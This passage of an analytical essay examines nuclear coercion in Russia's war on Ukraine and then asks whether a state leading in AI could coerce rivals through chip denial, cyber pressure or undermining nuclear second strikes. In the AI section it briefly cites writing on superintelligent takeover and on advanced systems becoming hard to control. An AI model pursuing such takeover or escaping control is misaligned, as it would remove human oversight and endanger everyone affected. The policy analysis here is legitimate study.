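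Russia has a nuclear monopoly over Ukraine but no nuclear superiority over the United States, which led the effort to arm Ukraine in the first years of the war. The Carnegie Endowment paper put Russia's stockpile about 12 percent above America's in 2023, and each country could destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. Superior numbers therefore cannot explain anything Russia gained from Washington. Russia does have far more weapons than Britain or France, but both are allied with the United States.

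According to *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), Russia exercised its nuclear launch systems a week before it attacked Ukraine, and as the attack began, Putin warned other countries not to stand in his way. Soon afterwards he put his nuclear forces on a "special mode of readiness". *Fear and laughing on Russia's nuclear blackmail attempts in Ukraine*, from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, reports that this order puzzled both foreign observers and the nuclear forces themselves.

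Ukraine did not yield. That autumn its army inflicted heavy losses on the Russians around the southern city of Kherson. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, writes that nuclear risk had not been so prominent since the Cuban missile crisis. Ukraine kept attacking, and in November Russia withdrew from the city. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded part of Russia.

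It is less clear that Russia ever made a nuclear compellent threat against Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* describes implicit nuclear threats as part of a campaign to coerce Ukraine and deter the West, alongside ordinary force and information warfare. Downes and Glaser left the war off their list. In their 2024 draft, they thought Putin might still try a nuclear ultimatum if he were losing, and that it could perhaps win limited concessions. But Ukraine had already shown great resolve by fighting a nuclear power, and Russia would have to consider a massive conventional response from NATO or even American nuclear retaliation.

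Whatever one makes of Russia's threats, its mere possession of a nuclear arsenal therefore failed to persuade Ukraine to submit, before the invasion or after it. Fanlo and Sukin's theory covers only crises between nuclear powers, but their reasoning fits this case well, because yielding would have endangered Ukraine's existence as an independent state.

### What Ukraine's suppliers held back

Russia also threatened the governments that were arming Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association review, it aimed to keep NATO from intervening directly and to limit the quantity, quality and use of the weapons NATO sent. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs sees strong indications that Russian officials also made nuclear threats in private to discourage the supply of long-range weapons, combat aircraft and certain armoured vehicles. These were mostly deterrent threats by Sechser's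 rule, since they concerned deliveries that had not yet happened.

Some leaders openly cited the risk of nuclear war as a reason for caution. In April 2022 the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, defended his reluctance to send heavy weapons by saying that "there must not be a nuclear war". According to *Shadow of the bomb*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, his alternative was for Germany to give tanks and infantry fighting vehicles to its eastern European allies, which would pass their old Soviet models on to Ukraine. This delayed the help and left Ukraine with worse equipment.

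The United States also hesitated, and in the summer of 2023 it had still not agreed to send Ukraine ATACMS, a long-range missile. An Atlantic Council commentary from that time quotes Philip Breedlove, a retired American general, as saying "we are deterred, we are intimidated".

Nuclear threats could work partly through public opinion. In a large survey in Germany, Russian nuclear threats increased people's fear of escalation and their support for restraint. *Coercive Nuclear Threats Under Domestic Dissonance* (Sukin and Seitz, 2026) examines how public opinion can both enable and constrain nuclear coercion.

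But the suppliers eventually sent most of these weapons. Germany agreed to provide its own Leopard tanks in January 2023. Ukraine first fired ATACMS missiles that October, and in November 2024 the United States let it use them against targets inside Russia. Western governments gradually lifted many of their restrictions between 2022 and 2025. Each time they crossed a supposed Russian red line and Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, its next warning must have seemed less credible. Khrushchev's deadlines over Berlin lost credibility in the same way.

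Analysts disagree about how far Russian intimidation succeeded. Deslandes, who studied two Russian attempts at brinkmanship, judges that they mostly failed because NATO governments responded firmly without escalating. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* concludes that governments resisted Russian intimidation, but that it had some success in constraining military aid. These judgements are compatible, because Russia failed to stop the deliveries, but a tank is worth much less in a war if it arrives a year late.

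The delays had other possible causes, such as small stockpiles, the time it takes to train crews, and fear of a conventional war with Russia. A leader may also find it easier to talk about nuclear war than to admit that he does not want to spend the money. Still, Scholz gave his reason at the time, while leading a government Russia was trying to influence, so his statement is better evidence than most of what survives from the Cold War. The threats probably slowed some deliveries and limited how Ukraine could use certain weapons, though nobody has measured by how much.

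Writers also disagree about whether Russia caused this restraint or the West imposed it on itself. Idarand writes that Western governments set red lines for themselves. If they withheld weapons that Russia had not specifically warned them about, they made the kind of silent concessions that Downes and Glaser have never seen. In *Weaponizing Risk*, Echevarria (2025) denies that NATO deterred itself. In his view, NATO faced a nuclear-armed opponent that cared more about Ukraine than NATO did, and its leaders managed the danger responsibly, although their caution also made deterrence easier for Russia. His explanation relies on the stakes, and it fits a relationship in which neither side had nuclear superiority.

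The larger effect may have been that NATO governments hardly considered sending their armies to fight Russia. None did, and President Joe Biden said in March 2022 that a direct conflict would be World War III. He might have stayed out anyway, since the United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine. In the first three years of the war, Russia also refrained from bombing the depots in Poland through which weapons for Ukraine passed, and NATO's own nuclear weapons are an obvious reason.

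By 2026 the threats seemed to be becoming less effective. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, an essay in a Columbia University journal, argues that Russian signalling constrained Western aid in the early years but had largely stopped working by late 2025. It attributes the change to showy demonstrations of new weapons, which had exposed the gap between Russia's propaganda and its capabilities, and to a Trump administration that no longer reacted as Moscow expected.

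Russian officials still kept making nuclear threats. RealClearDefense (2026) reported in March that Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, had accused Britain and France of planning to transfer nuclear weapons and threatened a "symmetrical response". The article urges the West to call Putin's bluff. Chatham House, a British research institute, also warns against over-reacting to Russian threats, because a state can create an impression of nuclear danger without intending to attack. Neither argument removes the danger that Schelling identified, because a bluff can also escalate out of control.

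### Whether a pointed gun has been used

Daniel Ellsberg argued in his 1981 essay "Call to Mutiny" that, contrary to common belief, American presidents had used nuclear weapons repeatedly since Nagasaki, in the way that someone uses a gun when he points it at another person's head in a confrontation, whether or not he pulls the trigger. He later added that the best use of a gun is to get one's way without firing it.

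Ellsberg counts threatening someone with a weapon as using it, and as a description this is hard to dispute. A robber who points a gun at a shopkeeper has used it whether the shopkeeper empties the till or refuses and the robber leaves with nothing. Ellsberg's argument therefore covers failed threats as well as successful ones, and it does not depend on the disputed evidence about whether nuclear threats work.

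But a threat that nobody carries out is still morally different from killing. The shopkeeper survives, and courts treat armed robbery and murder as different crimes. The American nuclear statements of March 1955 killed no one, while the strikes that commanders were planning on the Chinese coast might have killed many thousands. This is consistent with Ellsberg's argument, which was about what counts as using a weapon, because some uses can be much worse than others.

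Brinkmanship makes the difference smaller because it works by creating a real danger. If a government runs a 1% risk of a war that would kill 100 million people, it will probably kill nobody, but such gambles kill a million people on average, and most of the people they endanger have no say. A pure bluff is less serious. The B-29s that Truman sent to Britain in 1948 could not carry atomic bombs, so they added less to the danger than the armed bombers of October 1962 did.

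Ellsberg's comparison also requires someone to point the gun, so it does not obviously apply to a state that makes no threat but whose neighbours defer to it anyway. Stimson's image of a weapon on the hip fits that situation better. The owner may be exploiting his neighbours' fear or may simply own a gun, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

These views lead to different judgements of a dominant power that has not fired its nuclear weapons. On Ellsberg's view, it earns no credit for restraint just because it has not fired them, since it may have been threatening people the whole time. If killing matters most, Eisenhower deserves considerable credit for withholding permission to use nuclear weapons in 1958, when his military chiefs were pressing for it, despite the threats he had made three years earlier.

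On either view, a government shows restraint only when it gives up something it could have had. The dominant state in the invented example got what it wanted in 70 disputes without making a threat, so the lack of threats in those disputes is not evidence of restraint. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States failed to get its way over Romania, Bulgaria and the Baruch Plan, but did not threaten the Soviet Union with atomic attack to change the result. That is better evidence of restraint, although the weakness of the early atomic force also gave the Americans a reason to hold back.

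## Whether a state that leads in AI could coerce without open use

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to take over the world. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite this period because they think one state may again get far ahead of the others. They disagree about whether such a lead would last and whether the leading state could use it to win concessions.

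### Decisive strategic advantage

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "decisive strategic advantage" to a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. A participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the book, notes that Bostrom meant complete domination of the world. The lead might come from superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

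The size of the lead a state needs depends on what its rivals have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Because today's great powers have nuclear weapons, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

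Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article that draws heavily on Bostrom's fifth chapter, attributes American restraint in the 1940s to human considerations. Exploiting the nuclear monopoly might have lacked public support and would have cost a great deal. Walker thinks a dominant AI system might face few such barriers. He imagines a state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone, or one that used a digital version of the Baruch Plan to persuade other nations to give up their own AI.

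It is doubtful that the American nuclear monopoly was a decisive advantage that the United States declined to use. In Grace's discussion, Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another participant replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The reply fits the evidence better, because the Americans had few bombs and few competent crews. The monopoly is also a discouraging precedent for coercion, because Stalin conceded so little.

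Later writers have used the comparison mainly as a forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He expects superintelligence to find an enemy's nuclear forces with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein and Salib are unsure that this would work, but write that if it did, the leading state would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world.

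### A coalition of democracies, and rivals who might stop it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for seeking such a lead in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of the technology's benefits in return for their support. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed. Supporters of this approach fear that an authoritarian government will otherwise gain the lead first, and some think it naive to expect that government to cooperate.

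The proposal does not require anyone to make a threat, but a government could see for itself that turning the coalition down would mean missing the benefits and still facing the coalition's superior forces.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, attacks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while supplying AI to the American military. Amodei himself wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, that it is deeply unclear whether human institutions are mature enough to wield the power that AI will give them.

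Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would not wait for anyone to finish building superintelligence. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect a great power to fear for its survival if another builds superintelligence alone, and to stop the project with cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on the computers and power supplies used for training. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about their paper, says that a complete monopoly on power would probably also require undermining other states' nuclear deterrents, which it calls "a high bar".

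Hendrycks and his co-authors present the threat of sabotage as deterrence. But by Sechser's rule, a rival's demand that a state abandon a project already under way would be compellence. The state would have to give up something it valued enormously and would have good reason to expect further demands.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments know this. But in that case China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was complete, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand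 what was at stake, did not know about the project, or believed that they could still win.

Katzke and Futerman also think such an advantage would require a very rapid jump in military capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A rapid jump would make the system harder to control, and whoever did control it might escape democratic checks at home. They favour a verifiable agreement not to build superintelligence. They assume that the advantage would be decisive and do not try to prove it.

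### Pressure that leaves nuclear arsenals alone

A leading state could coerce another country by controlling its access to advanced chips and the best models. It could refuse to supply them, or supply them and later threaten to stop. The threat would grow stronger as the country's industry, science and armed forces came to depend on them. The leading state could also use AI to break into a rival's networks, then disable something minor to show what else it could do.

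In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubted that such methods would achieve much against a nuclear power. Winter-Levy called the record of using sanctions, information campaigns and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed", and thought even that was generous. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet they can seldom make it do anything it strongly opposes.

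Winter-Levy's limit leaves two large gaps. First, it applies only to matters a nuclear state considers vital, such as its territory or the survival of its regime. Goldstein and Salib think a state that led in AI could win proxy wars, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over them. In their example, an America that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but probably could not stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. Second, most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those without a nuclear-armed ally could not use the risk of nuclear war to resist coercion.

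Nuclear warnings also do not reliably protect a state from attacks by other means. In 2025 Ukraine used cheap drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers, although Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* considers it most significant that the attack could happen at all. But *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* warns that small attacks may escalate, because low-level aggression between nuclear states makes an unintended nuclear detonation more likely.

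### Whether AI could remove a secure second strike

A leading state that could stop its rival from retaliating would escape the limits Winter-Levy describes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, likewise thinks AI's effect on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike forces. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways to defeat those forces: destroying all the rival's weapons in a "splendid first strike", cutting the communications that carry the launch order, or intercepting the missiles in flight.

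Submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern boats are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellites and underwater drones to search for them. A defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine to create false targets. The attacker would also have to find every boat at the same time, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

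AI looks more useful against the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could greatly reduce the area that US forces would have to search and bomb. But defenders can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys and driving the trucks faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

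A missile defence system has less than half an hour to pick out warheads from decoys and destroy them. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's arsenal, but not Russia's. He thinks AI could improve the tracking and perhaps the interceptors, but that adding decoys would still be cheaper than adding interceptors. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs.

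Winter-Levy is least certain about cyberattacks on command networks. Such attacks might at least delay a response while other forces looked for the submarines. But some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leadership.

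The attacker would have to do all this within minutes or hours, without having rehearsed it against the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview in November 2025, summarises her guests as saying that even a 95 percent effective first strike would not change the stakes.

Many American officials and some scholars disagree, because they think there is a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Jervis and Kroenig disagree on the same point, and the critical-risk formula shows why it matters for coercion. In the earlier invented example, two states could destroy each other, and the critical risk was 0.99% for the stronger side and 0.90% for the weaker. If AI reduced the stronger side's expected loss from 1,000 to 90, its critical risk would rise to 10% while the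 weaker side's stayed the same. The weaker side would then have to value the prize about twelve times as much to match it.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make that kind of difference. In his view, nuclear forces survive because finding and stopping them all costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. He expects AI to take over most of the design, testing and paperwork that make aerospace equipment expensive. If interceptors then cost $100,000 each and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the cost advantage.

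Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s the leader could afford radar and laser satellites to detect submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which might reduce first-strike deaths from millions to tens of thousands. He believes that a state able to do this would have enormous bargaining power even if it never used a nuclear weapon.

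Pimpale's cost argument is a serious reply to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, because several of their countermeasures depend on hiding costing less than finding. It is less convincing on the remaining uncertainty, since a president could not be sure that cheap satellites had found every submarine, and one of the systems he proposes needs clear weather. His forecast also relies on AI's recent progress in software and mathematics carrying over to fields of engineering where he admits its abilities are much less developed.

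Even a failed attempt to remove a rival's second-strike capability would be dangerous, because a state that feared for its arsenal might build more warheads, let junior officers launch them or automate retaliation. Automation could also strengthen a threat, since binding oneself irrevocably was the first of Ellsberg's four ways to make a threat believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The weaker side, as well as the leader, could use automation this way.

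### Whether usable threats would work better

Nuclear weapons meet neither of Sechser and Fuhrmann's conditions for an effective compellent threat, because they cannot seize what the threatener demands and using them would have serious consequences for the threatener. Some AI capabilities might come closer to meeting these conditions. If so, the poor record of nuclear threats would be weak evidence about threats to use those capabilities. Sechser and Fuhrmann did not write about AI, so the entries in this table are inferences from their conditions.

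| Means (all entries inferred) | Can it seize what the leader demands? | What it costs the leader to carry out | What the target can do once it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | No | Isolation, and perhaps retaliation | Little, if it has no nuclear weapons or nuclear ally |
| Withholding chips or models | No, but it can deny the target something valuable | Lost sales, and a customer with a reason to build its own | Stockpile, smuggle or find another supplier |
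| Cyber pressure | Data or money, but not territory | Little for a small attack, unless it escalates | Repair the weakness |
| Weakening a nuclear deterrent | No, but it could free the leader's army to do so | Vast sums, and the danger of a pre-emptive attack | Hide, disperse or enlarge its forces |

Nuclear and AI coercion differ mainly in how much carrying out the threat would harm the state that makes it. A nuclear power can threaten only to risk full-scale war, but a state that controls chips can delay one shipment, then ten, and resume them all when the target complies. It can also prove that it is serious without ruining itself. The threat is therefore easier to believe, though the target can also endure the punishment more easily.

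Deniability is a more doubtful benefit. A power cut that might have been an accident gives the target no reason to change its policy, because the target does not know who caused it or what they want. Nixon's alert of October 1969 failed partly for this reason. The leading state could avoid this problem by telling the target in private what it did and what it wants, while denying everything in public. The target would then be more willing to yield, because it could do so without humiliation. Private pressure might work better than a public ultimatum if the target believes the message.

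If a state that leads in AI weakened a rival's nuclear deterrent, it would no longer risk retaliation, but the rest of the world would still find a nuclear attack unacceptable. The state would more likely use its advantage to protect a conventional campaign, much as Russia has used its nuclear arsenal to protect its invasion of Ukraine. It could then seize what it wanted with ordinary troops.

The ability to hurt an opponent easily evidently does not guarantee that it will give in, which is a good reason not to expect too much coercive power from a lead in AI. Conventional force is usable too, but most of the threats in Sechser's data that relied on it failed. Winter-Levy adds that America had unquestionable technological dominance over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both.

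### Secrets and short leads

To frighten a rival, a state has to let the rival know what it can do. The atomic bombs on Guam in 1951 could hardly have influenced Chinese leaders, who apparently did not know about them. But when the United States revealed its missile lead in 1961, it gave Khrushchev a reason to put missiles in Cuba.

AI could worsen this dilemma. Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not notice if the United States used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects, whereas they would notice thousands of new satellites or sensors across the ocean floor and have time to respond. The capability that would be easiest to keep would be the least useful for coercion, because revealing it would help rivals counter it. A rival would start moving its launchers differently if the leader revealed that it could find them, and would look for the flaw and fix it if the leader demonstrated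 a way into a network. Withholding chips largely avoids this problem because it does not depend on surprise.

A leader might try to reveal a result and hide the method, for example by telling a rival the location of one of the rival's submarines. But the rival would not know whether the leader could find the others or had been lucky. It would probably assume the worst and change its procedures.

A lead also has to last long enough to be useful. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, expects advantages in finding and hiding nuclear forces to be fleeting and hard to assess at the time. AI can help the hiding side by improving its decoys and creating false data. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that adversaries may use the same technologies to restore the balance.

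How long a lead a state would need depends on the kind of coercion. A few months might be enough to exploit a flaw in a network. The satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes would take years to build, and the first satellite in a planned American radar constellation is not due for launch until 2028. A follower that caught up in the meantime could build missiles as cheaply as the leader built interceptors. Winter-Levy argues more generally that AI has to improve faster than threatened states can adapt. He thinks this could happen if systems went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, though armies and governments would still need time to test and adopt what those systems produced.

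The two sides may disagree about who is ahead. In 1949, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some American officials still refused to believe it. Modern War Institute points out that no comparable evidence will reveal the first superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans by succeeding with cheaply built models, which suggests that a government can easily misjudge a rival's progress. A leading state will find it hard to coerce rivals who do not believe it is ahead, and it may be tempted to prove its lead.

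### What an outsider could observe

Suppose a democratic state leads in AI and makes no public threats. Over several years, other governments adopt its export rules, drop claims against its allies and close their own most advanced AI projects. An outsider would not know from this alone whether those governments were afraid, had received something in return, or had changed their minds.

Amodei's proposal to share the benefits of AI shows how hard it would be to tell a reward from a threat. The offer is a reward, but it also implies that a country can lose its share. Sechser's attention to material facts offers one way to distinguish the two. Taking away access that a country already has makes it worse off, whereas declining to offer new access leaves its situation unchanged. This distinction may not reassure a country whose neighbors are all growing richer and better armed.

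Some evidence would probably be public. An outsider could check whether export licence approvals slowed after a government refused a request and sped up after it agreed. Companies develop much of the technology, so a cut-off might look like a commercial decision, but a pattern across several companies would be harder to explain that way. An outsider could also compare countries that depend on the leader's chips and models with similar countries that do not. If only the dependent countries conceded, dependence would be a likely cause.

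The order of events would matter as much as it did in Korea in 1953, when China's main concession came before the supposed nuclear warning. A concession would need another explanation if it came before the leading state had shown what its AI could do, or if the government making it seemed unworried. A frightened government would probably look for other suppliers, protect its networks or move its missiles even while it cooperated, and outsiders could see some of this.

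The best evidence of such coercion would be in the target government's records, which might stay closed for decades. If the leading state were a democracy, its legislature, courts and newspapers could uncover some of its conduct sooner, particularly if the state had withheld goods from a customer willing to complain. They would be much less likely to uncover a private warning about a cyberattack.

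Finding no threat would not be enough to show that the leading state had held back. There would also need to be evidence that it passed up something it could have gained, such as the closure of a rival's AI project.
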